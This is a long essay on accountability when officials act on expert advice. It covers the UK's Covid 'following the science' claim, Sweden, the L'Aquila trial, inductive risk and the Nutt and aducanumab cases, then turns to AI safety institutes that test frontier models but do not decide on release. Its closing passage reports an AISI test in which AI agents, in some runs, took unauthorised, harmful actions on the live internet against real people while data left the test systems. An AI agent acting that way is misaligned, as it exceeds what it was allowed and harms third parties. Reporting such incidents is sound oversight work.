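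When Parliament gives a minister the power to take a decision, the minister cannot lawfully hand that power to someone else, although civil servants may act in the minister's name. Trueblood (2020), in *‘Following the Science’*, points out that the Coronavirus Act let a minister close schools temporarily and required the minister only to "have regard to" the chief medical officer's advice. The minister therefore had to consider the advice but could reject it, and SAGE had no power to order closures.

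### What leaders said in three countries

Politicians elsewhere also claimed to be following the science. *Public Health Decision-making is More Than Just “Following the Science”*, by MacAulay, Fafard and colleagues, is a qualitative content analysis of how national and regional leaders used the claim. It covers prominent national newspapers in Australia, Canada and the UK from March to September 2020, including French-language coverage in Canada. When leaders made the claim, they were often defending contested decisions about mass events, borders, masks and schools.

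Politicians distanced themselves from pandemic decisions by pointing either to a process, such as expert guidelines, or to a person, usually a chief medical officer, as if that official had made the decisions. Opponents of the policies sometimes also treated the official as the decision-maker. Fafard and Cassola write in *Just following the science* that politicians first cited scientific advice to make their policies look legitimate and later used it as "a shield to fend off criticism".

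The study is good evidence of how leaders talked, but it doesn't show how common deflection was, because a search for politicians who invoked science will miss those who said "this was my decision". It also cannot show whether the public blamed leaders who invoked science any less.

Some of those involved gave innocent reasons for using the phrase. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's first minister, told the Inquiry that following the science was a "comfort blanket" for a frightened society. Her health minister, Robin Swann, denied that it put too much responsibility on scientists, saying that they advised and politicians decided. Vallance thought ministers had probably wanted to show that they were listening, but also that people wanted to "slightly hide behind" the science at times.

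### Where policy matched the advice

The claim was fairly accurate in the first weeks. Cairney (2021), in *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, compared SAGE's minutes and papers with government policy up to the first lockdown and found them highly consistent. On 5 March, SAGE saw no evidence that banning very large gatherings would reduce transmission. On 13 March, it recognised that the UK had more cases than expected, but still found "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" isolating households or protecting older people.

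SAGE changed its advice on 16 March and called for more social distancing as soon as possible. Johnson announced voluntary restrictions the same day. On 18 March, SAGE listed closing schools, leisure venues and indoor workplaces as the measures with the strongest support, and on 23 March Johnson ordered a lockdown.

The scientists had recognised how many people might die. A paper for SAGE's meeting on 26 February assumed that the virus would infect 80% of the population and kill 1% of those infected. In a population of about 65.6 million, that would mean 524,800 deaths if the government did nothing. The scientists were much less certain how soon the peak would come. According to the BBC's health correspondent, Nick Triggle, key advisers later admitted that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading.

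Speed matters because infections grow exponentially. On 16 March, SAGE thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, doubling every five or six days. If 5,000 daily infections double every five days, they reach 20,000 after ten days and 80,000 after 20. At that rate, a one-week delay leaves about 2.6 times as many daily infections.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* states that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Modelling suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. SAGE changed its advice on 16 March, the day the earlier lockdown would have begun, so ministers cannot easily blame its previous advice for the week's delay. The Inquiry also thought that even earlier restrictions might have shortened a lockdown or made it unnecessary, but ministers would have had to go further than SAGE was recommending to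 impose them.

The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020), based on interviews with officials, scientific advisers and SAGE members, concludes that lockdown came late partly because ministers looked to scientists for judgements that only politicians could make. On this account, the slogan misled the public, but ministers also acted on it. They waited for scientists to tell them when to restrict people's freedom, although the answer depended partly on how many deaths and how much disruption the country would accept.

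### Where policy departed from the advice

From the summer of 2020, ministers more often acted against the advice or without asking for it. The Inquiry, the Institute for Government and Jarman, Rozenblum and colleagues (2022), in *Role of scientific advice in covid-19 policy*, give these examples:

| Date | Scientific advice | Government's decision for England |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Easing restrictions was high-risk | Eased most of them on 4 July |
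| August 2020 | None, because ministers did not consult the scientists | Subsidised restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme |
| Autumn 2020 | Impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown | Chose weaker measures, then a national lockdown on 5 November |
| May 2021 | Require masks in schools | Did not require them |
| February 2022 | No clear support for ending restrictions | Ended almost all of them and cut back testing |

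Scientists' disagreement did not by itself make these decisions improper, because ministers also had to consider jobs, schooling and personal freedom. But ministers who made them could not accurately claim to be following the science.

Ministers began to move away from the claim in about May 2020, according to *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?*, a study based on 93 interviews with ten scientific advisers during the pandemic. That November the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told MPs that "following" implied an "automaticity" that left out ministers' judgement. He preferred "guided by", because the government had not always followed the advice. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen the limits of "following the science" as early as 28 February, after a conversation with Whitty. Hallett notes that the government's communications did not reflect this.

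The language changed at about the time outsiders became able to check the claim. At first the government kept SAGE's minutes and membership secret, and a former chief scientific adviser, David King, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give advice in public. The government released the first SAGE papers on 20 March, most participants' names on 4 May and the minutes of all meetings so far on 29 May. After that it usually published minutes within two weeks. A minister who claimed to follow SAGE while ignoring it could now expect journalists to notice. Ministers may have changed their language for this reason, or because they were starting to give more weight to the economy. Both happened within a few weeks, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

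Once SAGE's advice was published, the public could read it but not the Treasury's, so science could look like the only thing ministers had considered. Hallett found that economic concerns had weighed heavily in the decision to reopen that summer. She recommends that governments also routinely publish economic and social advice in future emergencies.

Ministers turned to the scientists again to justify the second lockdown. In late October 2020 the government publicly cited draft "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which estimate how bad an epidemic could realistically become if nobody takes countermeasures. Many people mistook them for forecasts. When deaths stayed well below the highest figures, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers. But the scenarios assumed no countermeasures, and the government then imposed a lockdown, so the lower deaths did not prove the modellers wrong.

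### Whether the advisers set policy

Some people think the scientists had too much power, and there is serious evidence for this in the early record. Cairney distinguishes between advice that reduces uncertainty, such as an estimate of how fast a virus spreads, and advice that reduces ambiguity about what the problem is. The second kind has much more influence over policy, and SAGE gave both. It treated the virus as something to manage within the health service's capacity, and on 13 March it agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. A minister who accepted this had little reason to consider elimination, which some outside scientists favoured.

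Ministers were also poorly equipped to challenge the advice. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson was "bamboozled" and could not grasp doubling times, though Hallett stresses that other ministers struggled too. The Treasury had no model of what a lockdown, or the lack of one, would cost, so for months the scientists had figures when the economists often did not. In October 2020, Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

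In Northern Ireland one adviser, the chief medical officer Michael McBride, formally held some policy power. He was responsible for public health policy within the health department and took on part of the operational response. Hallett recommends making the job purely advisory, with no management duties.

Many advisers in London wanted less influence over policy than ministers seemed to offer them. One told interviewers in April 2020 that policymakers would ask what to do, the scientists would ask what the policymakers wanted to achieve, and "we just go round and round in circles". Advisers sometimes sent back questions that were not scientific. Another adviser worried that people would blame scientists for decisions they had not made.

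The advice also included guesses about politics. Jarman and colleagues report that SAGE initially ruled out an immediate lockdown because it thought the public would not tolerate one, although the social science on this was unclear. Cairney likewise found that advisers considered what ministers would accept. Richard Southwood's working party on mad cow disease had left out a wider ban on cattle offal for much the same reason. When ministers followed SAGE in early March, they were partly following its members' guesses about what ministers and the public would accept.

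By September 2020 some advisers were openly trying to persuade the government to impose a circuit breaker. They wrote one-page summaries warning that the country was back where it had been in late February or early March. On 20 September, Johnson also heard from scientists who disagreed with SAGE, and the government did not adopt the proposal, as it would have done if the advisers had been in charge. The claim that they set policy is reasonable for early March, when their judgement largely determined the timing, but ministers chose to accept that judgement and could have overruled it.

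### Sweden

Johnson also consulted Anders Tegnell that day, the state epidemiologist at Sweden's Public Health Agency. The agency led Sweden's response, which relied mainly on voluntary measures instead of a lockdown. Sweden's constitution bars ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case or apply a law, but the government sets agencies' tasks and budgets, and it kept the power to ban large gatherings. Sweden's arrangement was therefore closer to delegation than the UK's, although the government did not give up control of the overall strategy.

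In June 2020 the Swedish government appointed an independent commission, chaired by the former judge Mats Melin, to examine the response. The Corona Commission's first report, published that December, attributed deaths in elderly care mainly to the spread of the virus in society, but also to long-standing weaknesses in care homes. The commission held the current government and its predecessors ultimately responsible for those weaknesses. The same day, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* published an interview in which the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, said that most experts had not seen the second wave coming.

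In its final report, in February 2022, the commission divided responsibility between the agency and the government. It considered the voluntary approach broadly right, but thought Sweden should have taken stricter measures in February and March 2020. It criticised the agency's early response and found that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the agency, where one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible for the assessments. The commission said ministers should have sought other views and taken the lead from the beginning, despite the agency's independence.

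Both inquiries held that relying on experts did not relieve politicians of responsibility. Hallett thought UK ministers had obscured their responsibility for decisions they had made, while the Swedish commission thought its government had left too much of the leadership to an agency. Sweden's legal separation is a weaker defence than it first appears, because although ministers could not dictate some of the agency's decisions, they were free to ask other scientists whether it was right.

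### Whether the shield held

Scientists did receive some of the blame, including abuse and threats. Hallett thinks the slogan may have contributed to this by implying that scientists had dictated policy. Whitty supported publishing scientific advice by default but worried that naming advisers could expose them and their families to attack and discourage good scientists from helping. In Canada, trust in chief medical officers as sources of information on Covid-19 fell steadily between 2021 and 2023. Writing in The Conversation, researchers from the newspaper study suspect that politicians' messages contributed to the decline but accept that the cause is uncertain.

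Advisers could also lose their positions, and agencies could be abolished. The modeller Neil Ferguson left SAGE in May 2020 after breaking social distancing rules. Trueblood argues that if scientists direct decisions, the public will expect to be able to remove them, as it can politicians. If Ferguson was only an academic giving advice, his private life was nobody's business. In August 2020, Hancock announced the abolition of Public Health England, the government's public health agency. Cairney notes that most accounts treated this as part of a "blame game" between ministers and advisers.

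Two years later, while campaigning to replace Johnson as prime minister, Rishi Sunak told *The Spectator* that the government had been wrong to give scientists so much power. Sunak had been chancellor during the lockdowns. His complaint fits the first lockdown better than it fits his own best-known pandemic policy, Eat Out to Help Out. According to the Institute for Government, scientists had no say in that scheme and thought it "epidemiologically illiterate". Sunak maintains that it prevented "devastating" job losses and did not cause the second wave.

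The UK Inquiry placed most of the blame on politicians. It summed up the response of all four governments as "too little, too late" and described a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of the UK government. It praised the quality of SAGE's advice but found that its usefulness was limited, partly because ministers failed to state clear objectives. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that Hallett also criticised the health department's most senior civil servant, Chris Wormald, for not correcting Hancock's "unjustified" assurances that the department could cope.

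This verdict is rather kind to the scientists, given how hesitant SAGE was until the middle of March. But it follows the legal division of power, since only ministers could impose a lockdown and they could do so before SAGE recommended it. Hallett's report appeared in November 2025, more than five years after the first lockdown. Johnson, Hancock and Sunak had all left government by then, so they could no longer lose their jobs over her findings, though their reputations could still suffer.

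## Does advisory status leave a decision without an owner?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's verdict on ministers came late, but it did come. Some critics of advisory committees fear that nobody will ever answer for a decision that a minister bases on expert advice. The argument runs as follows:

1. The advisers had no authority to decide, so they do not answer for the outcome.
2. The minister followed the advice, and says that the advice settled the choice.
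3. Parliament, the courts and voters accept both of these claims.
4. Therefore nobody answers for the decision.

The minister's claim that the advice settled the choice is hard to reconcile with the advisers' claim that they are not responsible because they lacked formal authority. If the advice settled the choice, the advisers in effect made it, and their lack of authority is a weak excuse. If it did not, the minister made the choice. The argument that advisory status leaves a decision without an owner therefore depends heavily on whether those who could impose consequences accept both claims.

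### Many hands, and decisions nobody was asked to take

People often confuse this argument with the problem of many hands, a term used by the American political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he applied the idea to the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission wrote that its aim had "not been to assign individual blame", and attributed much of the failure to general causes such as a lack of imagination. Thompson notes that nobody can redesign an official's job from a finding that everyone should have been more imaginative.

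When many people contribute to a failure, Thompson suggests describing it narrowly to identify who was responsible for what. No individual caused all the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but particular people neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Such detail helps much less in dividing responsibility between an adviser and a minister, because everyone may know exactly what each of them did and still disagree about what their roles make them answerable for.

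A third gap appears when nobody has the job of making a particular decision. A town might have a flood forecaster, a mayor and a fire service, but no one whose duty is to decide when to empty the care home by the river. If the residents drown, an investigator may find that everybody did their own job properly. Thompson's remedy for badly designed organisations would help. He wants governments to name particular people to watch over an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that the public knows whom to blame if they fail.

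### What the L'Aquila scientists answered for

Thompson (2010) writes in *The Responsibility of Advisers* that the ministers of Chinese emperors could reportedly expect to lose their feet or be pickled in brine when a decision went wrong. Modern advisers face less severe punishment, but in 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison after an earthquake.

From October 2008 a swarm of mostly small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Experts had known for at least 20 years that many buildings there were weak. An amateur seismologist, Giampaolo Giuliani, added to the alarm by predicting a large earthquake from radon emissions, a method that seismologists do not accept. On the morning of 30 March 2009 the region's civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake followed that afternoon.

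Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Department of Civil Protection, then called a meeting in L'Aquila of the Major Risks Committee, the experts who advise the Italian state on disasters. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs the events from more than 1,100 pages of court documents. The department's letter asked the members "to carefully analyse the scientific and civil protection issues" that the tremors raised. In a phone call to a regional politician, Daniela Stati, Bertolaso described the meeting as "more of a media move" to calm people. "Instead of us talking," he told her, the best seismologists would talk, and would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence because they released energy and so prevented a big earthquake.

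That theory was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a hundred magnitude 4 tremors release less than 4% of the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

The call is unusually direct evidence of Bertolaso's motive. He wanted the scientists' authority for a message he had already chosen, which is close to what Boswell calls a substantiating use of expertise. But he doesn't seem to have been arranging for them to take the blame, since he apparently expected nothing to happen.

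The committee met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, added that L'Aquila was in a seismic area, that a big earthquake would come sooner or later, and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better. Stati thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

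Residents heard a simpler message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who said in a television interview that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. He suggested they drink a glass of Montepulciano wine instead of worrying. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting and it aired afterwards. AGI (2016), an Italian news agency, places the interview after the meeting, but Imperiale and Vanclay also put it earlier in the day. If the interview came first, De Bernardinis cited the experts' conclusion before they had met.

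At 3:32am on 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them would have left their homes that night if the authorities had not reassured them.

#### The trial and the appeals

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. Thousands of scientists signed petitions against what they saw as an attack on science. *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012), a commentary on the verdict, called that view misguided, because the prosecutor himself had started from the premise that nobody can predict an earthquake. Billi faulted the defendants for assessing the risk in a way that was "too approximate, generic and ineffective". Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reported that he also blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media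 operation.

An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Imperiale and Vanclay compare the two courts' reasoning, which differed on almost every point:

| Issue | First trial, 2012 | Appeal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the meeting | An official meeting whose public role everyone there understood | Not official, because too few members came; the scientists were only advising the department |
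| What the scientists had to assess | All the factors in the risk, including weak buildings and where people lived | No regulation defined a proper assessment, and their analysis of the tremors was correct |
| Who answered for public statements | The scientists as well, who should have corrected misleading ones | Only the department |

Italy's Supreme Court upheld the result in November 2015. In its view, the scientists had a duty to give sound advice whatever the meeting's status, and they had met it by using the best available knowledge. The government, acting through the department and local authorities, was responsible for taking precautions and informing the public, and De Bernardinis had informed the public badly.

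The courts therefore accepted only part of the claim that advisers do not answer for outcomes. The scientists had no authority over the response, so they did not have to answer for what officials did with their advice. They did have to answer for the quality of that advice, and spent four years as defendants while judges examined it. Ordinary people may draw this distinction less carefully than the Supreme Court did. In the experiments, people partly blamed a delegate who had no fair option, which suggests that having little power does not reliably protect people from blame.

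Giving advice and using it were also less separate in L'Aquila than the appeal judgment implies. Barberi sat on the panel at the press conference. Another of the six, Mauro Dolce, ran the department's seismic risk office. Both men phoned Bertolaso that night to say the meeting "went as instructed". Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the acquittals were appropriate, but that seismologists still "need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated".

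Imperiale and Vanclay argue that the phone calls suggest a political stunt with the scientists as "stooges". That fairly describes what Bertolaso wanted, but the calls reveal little about the other four scientists. In a later civil case, judges in L'Aquila found that the evidence did not confirm that any expert except De Bernardinis had set out to calm the public, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024).

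#### Who owned the decision to reassure

Bertolaso stood trial separately. A judge acquitted him in September 2016, a few days before the time limit for the charges ran out, AGI reported. In the civil case over the deaths of seven students, the court decided that the prime minister's office was not to blame and that the students had been imprudent. It left their relatives with about €14,000 in legal costs, according to ANSA (2024). L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the court ruled this way because nobody had shown for certain that the reassurances had affected what the students did.

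The decision to reassure residents of L'Aquila had an owner in the sense used here, although many people there concluded that the state had let itself off. Bertolaso had the authority to call the meeting, and he had to explain himself to a court that could have punished him. An acquittal is also weak evidence about political responsibility. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), a discussion of the Supreme Court's judgment, the legal scholar Domenico Notaro argued that criminal law is poorly suited to harm that arises from collective disorganisation, because it requires a crime by a particular person.

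A more serious gap was that nobody decided what people in cracked buildings should do while the tremors continued. Imperiale and Vanclay's interviewees said the city had no civil protection plans. The region's technical head of civil protection spoke once at the meeting, to report that the police had identified the people spreading alarm. The appeal court thought the weakness of the buildings was irrelevant to the meeting's purpose, and it may have been right in law. But this means that the question most likely to have saved lives was not on anyone's agenda, and more care by the seismologists would not have changed that.

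### How much evidence is enough

When UK ministers spoke of "following the science", they implied that scientific advice had settled their decisions. Such a claim assumes that a scientific finding can determine what to do. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

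Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". An invented example shows why it matters in a case like L'Aquila. Suppose seismologists put the chance of a destructive earthquake in the coming week at 1 in 1,000. Asking all 70,000 residents to sleep elsewhere would cost €3.5 million and save 100 lives if the earthquake came. That averages 0.1 lives saved, or €35 million per life, and most governments would refuse. Asking only the 1,000 people in the worst buildings would cost €50,000 and save 50 lives if the earthquake came. That averages 0.05 lives saved, or €1 million per life, which many governments would pay. The seismologists' estimate is the same in both calculations, so the decision also depends on costs and values that are outside seismology.

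Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do about it. On this view, advisers can avoid value judgements altogether by writing "1 in 1,000" instead of "safe". Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has already judged that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

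Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that such judgements come up long before anyone writes a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting every borderline slide as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while counting none of them may leave people exposed. By the time a committee sees a table of tumour rates, someone has already chosen which error to risk, usually without telling the committee.

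In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but cannot take the place of evidence, so scientists may not simply believe whatever suits their politics. She also argued that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider the foreseeable harm of being wrong.

Jeffrey's proposal still has practical merit. Advisers who report a range of probabilities, and explain what would follow from each, leave more of the choice to the minister than advisers who write "most unlikely", as Southwood's working party did on mad cow disease. They cannot leave all of it, because ministers will not examine the underlying evidence, such as rat livers, themselves. So a minister who followed advice still chose how much risk to accept, and the advisers shared in that choice even if they reported only numbers.

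### Officials who overruled their advisers

In two well-known cases, officials took responsibility quite openly for decisions on which they had consulted experts. They would rarely do so if Parliament, the courts and voters always let ministers and advisers blame each other. In both cases, though, the officials had rejected the advice.

#### David Nutt and the classification of drugs

UK law sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for A. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's class, but they need not follow its advice. In 2008 the council recommended keeping cannabis in class C. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to B anyway, and Parliament approved. She accepted that the harm from stronger types of cannabis was uncertain, but argued that the government should err on the side of caution. This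 is consistent with Rudner's argument, since Smith could accept the council's reading of the evidence and still judge the consequences of a mistake differently. In early 2009 the government also rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy from A to B.

The council's chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, criticised these decisions in public. In a lecture that a research centre published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, then dismissed Nutt, writing that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy". Johnson said Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Within two weeks, five other members of the council resigned.

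It was clear that ministers, not the council, had decided the class of cannabis. Smith and Johnson had the authority, gave their reasons and took the criticism. Johnson had a point, since voters can remove a home secretary whose drug laws they dislike, but not a professor. But Nutt did not obviously confuse anyone by saying that ministers had departed from the advice. His statements made it easier to see who was responsible for the policy.

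#### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. After analysing more data, the company reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. Patients in the other trial had not benefited.

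In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, using accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, in this case the amount of amyloid. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that basis for approval. Three members resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the FDA's decision probably the worst drug approval in recent US history.

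Reasonable people could disagree about the approval even if they agreed about the evidence. Suppose approving a drug that works brings 10 units of benefit, and approving one that does not work does 30 units of harm through side effects, cost and false hope. Approval is worthwhile only if the drug has more than a 75% chance of working. A patient with no other treatment might put the harm at 5 units, which lowers the threshold to 33%. If the evidence suggests a 50% chance, that patient would favour approval, while someone who puts the harm at 30 units would oppose it. The head of the FDA's drug centre, Patrizia Cavazzoni, publicly made an argument of this kind, citing the need for treatments for a devastating disease.

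FDA officials did have to answer for the decision. The acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of the agency's dealings with Biogen, and two congressional committees later found that the approval process had been full of irregularities. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, mostly refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. But the FDA itself acts on delegated authority, so regulators owned the approval and no elected politician had to defend it as their own.

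### Whether advice protects only those who follow it

These cases are evidence against the claim that consulting experts always hides who made the decision. An official who overrules a committee cannot tell Parliament or voters that the committee decided. But the cases do not rule out that an official who agrees with the experts can hide behind them.

In both cases, there was also public pressure to overrule the advice. Many voters and newspapers favoured tougher drug laws, and patients' groups had campaigned for aducanumab. Officials may be most willing to take responsibility for a decision when they expect some credit for it. If a minister disagreed with a committee but followed its advice to stay out of trouble, there would be little record of it.

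If advice protects people mainly when they follow it, it can push them towards worse decisions. In an invented example, a harmful outcome brings a minister 10 units of blame without advice, 8 after following advice and 13 after rejecting it. The minister has good reason to think that the committee's preferred option carries a 30% risk of harm and the alternative 25%. Without a committee, the minister expects 3 units of blame from the riskier option and 2.5 from the safer one, and picks the safer. With the committee, the minister expects 2.4 units from following its advice and 3.25 from rejecting it, and picks the riskier. In most cases the committee will know more than the minister, and the same pressure will prevent a foolish decision. The pressure does harm when the minister knows something the committee does not, or when the committee was answering a narrower question than the one the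 minister has to decide.

Regulators' behaviour is consistent with this pressure. Audrey Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that the FDA had disagreed with about 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. It approved drugs against advice, as it later did with aducanumab, much less often than it refused or restricted drugs that the advisers supported. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than patients who would have benefited from one that was refused or restricted. However, the FDA's legal duty to demand good evidence could produce the same pattern even if regulators did not fear blame.

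### The case for keeping experts advisory

The argument from inductive risk is a reason not to let experts make the decisions themselves, even though that would stop officials hiding behind advice. If every important decision involves weighing one kind of error against another, it depends on somebody's values, and expertise in pharmacology does not entitle anyone to set those values for everybody else. Voters can at least remove politicians, and ministers can compare a committee's concerns with matters outside its field, such as policing or the cost of care.

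Experts without power may also speak more freely. A scientist who only advises can say that a risk is real but small without worrying that saying so will close a city. After the L'Aquila acquittals, the Edinburgh seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that fear of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion". Advisers who had to answer for outcomes would probably protect themselves by warning about everything, and people would soon stop listening.

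Advisers without power are not always frank. Southwood's group had no power, yet it fitted its advice to what it thought the ministry would accept. Nutt spoke very freely and lost his position. Advisers who want to keep some influence have a reason to be careful, while those who don't may have little effect. The principles that the government published after Nutt's dismissal do more for candour than advisory status alone. They protect advisers' freedom to speak, and under them ministers are expected to explain decisions that go against scientific advice.

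A stronger version of that duty to explain applies to UK climate policy. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the independent Climate Change Committee publishes advice to ministers on carbon budgets, which are five-year legal limits on the country's emissions. A minister who sets a budget at a different level must publish the reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every summer on the government's progress, and the government must respond to its points by 15 October. Ministers can still reply vaguely, and the Act does not require them to give reasons for accepting a recommended budget, so it does less to expose a minister who accepts the advice without thinking. Even so, L'Aquila had no comparable arrangement. The formal minutes of the 2009 meeting, which include Barberi's warning that a big earthquake would come sooner or later, are dated 6 April, the day the earthquake struck.

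## AI safety institutes that test models but do not decide on release

David Nutt and the L'Aquila seismologists advised governments that had the power to act. Government scientists who test frontier AI models, by contrast, usually inform a decision that belongs to a private company, the developer, which chooses when to release its model. The UK and US governments have each set up an institute that may examine a model before release, but neither can approve or forbid the release.

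### Who can do what before a release

Suppose a company in California has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it in both countries. It first runs its own tests. Under a 2025 California law (SB 53), a large developer must publish the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let California stop a release. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the way California implements the law will affect AI governance worldwide.

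The company may then let government testers examine the model. It may also give early access to a few trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Finally, it decides whether to offer the model to the public.

| Power | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | AISI, if the company agrees | Federal agencies, if the company agrees |
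| Advise | AISI can advise the company and ministers | Federal testers can advise the company and the White House |
| Delay | No specific legal power | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, plus informal requests |
| Forbid | No general power over AI models | No general power, but the government has used export controls |
| Decide to release | The company | The company |

Regulators in both countries can still act against particular breaches of the law. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access", safety evidence before release and a "power to stop".

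### The UK's institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and not an arm's-length body. A minister cannot plausibly claim to have had no control over it, which makes it a weaker shield from blame than an independent regulator would be.

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute would test advanced systems, do research and exchange information with companies and other governments. It would not be a regulator, its tests would not aim to label any system "safe", and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Ministers described safety as a responsibility shared by everyone who develops and deploys AI, but gave developers the job of testing their systems and dealing with the risks.

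Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) still has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. They nevertheless consider it highly effective, partly because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. AISI has not publicly asked for the power to set rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", although it hoped that its work on best practice could later inform formal standards.

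#### The interruption of access in 2026

On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

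The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request and that Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

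AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. AISI still published tests of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. That model was already on sale, so the tests could not warn anyone before its release.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House.

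If one of the withheld models had harmed people in Britain, AISI could have said that it never saw the model, and ministers could have said that they had no power to demand it. Anthropic could have pointed to the White House, which could have replied that it had only made a request. All these statements would have been true, but Anthropic would have borne the most responsibility, because it would have chosen both to comply with the request and to release the model.

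#### An incident in the institute's own tests

AISI does decide how to run its own tests. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. In 10 of the 122 runs of one exercise, AI agents being tested had taken unauthorised, harmful actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

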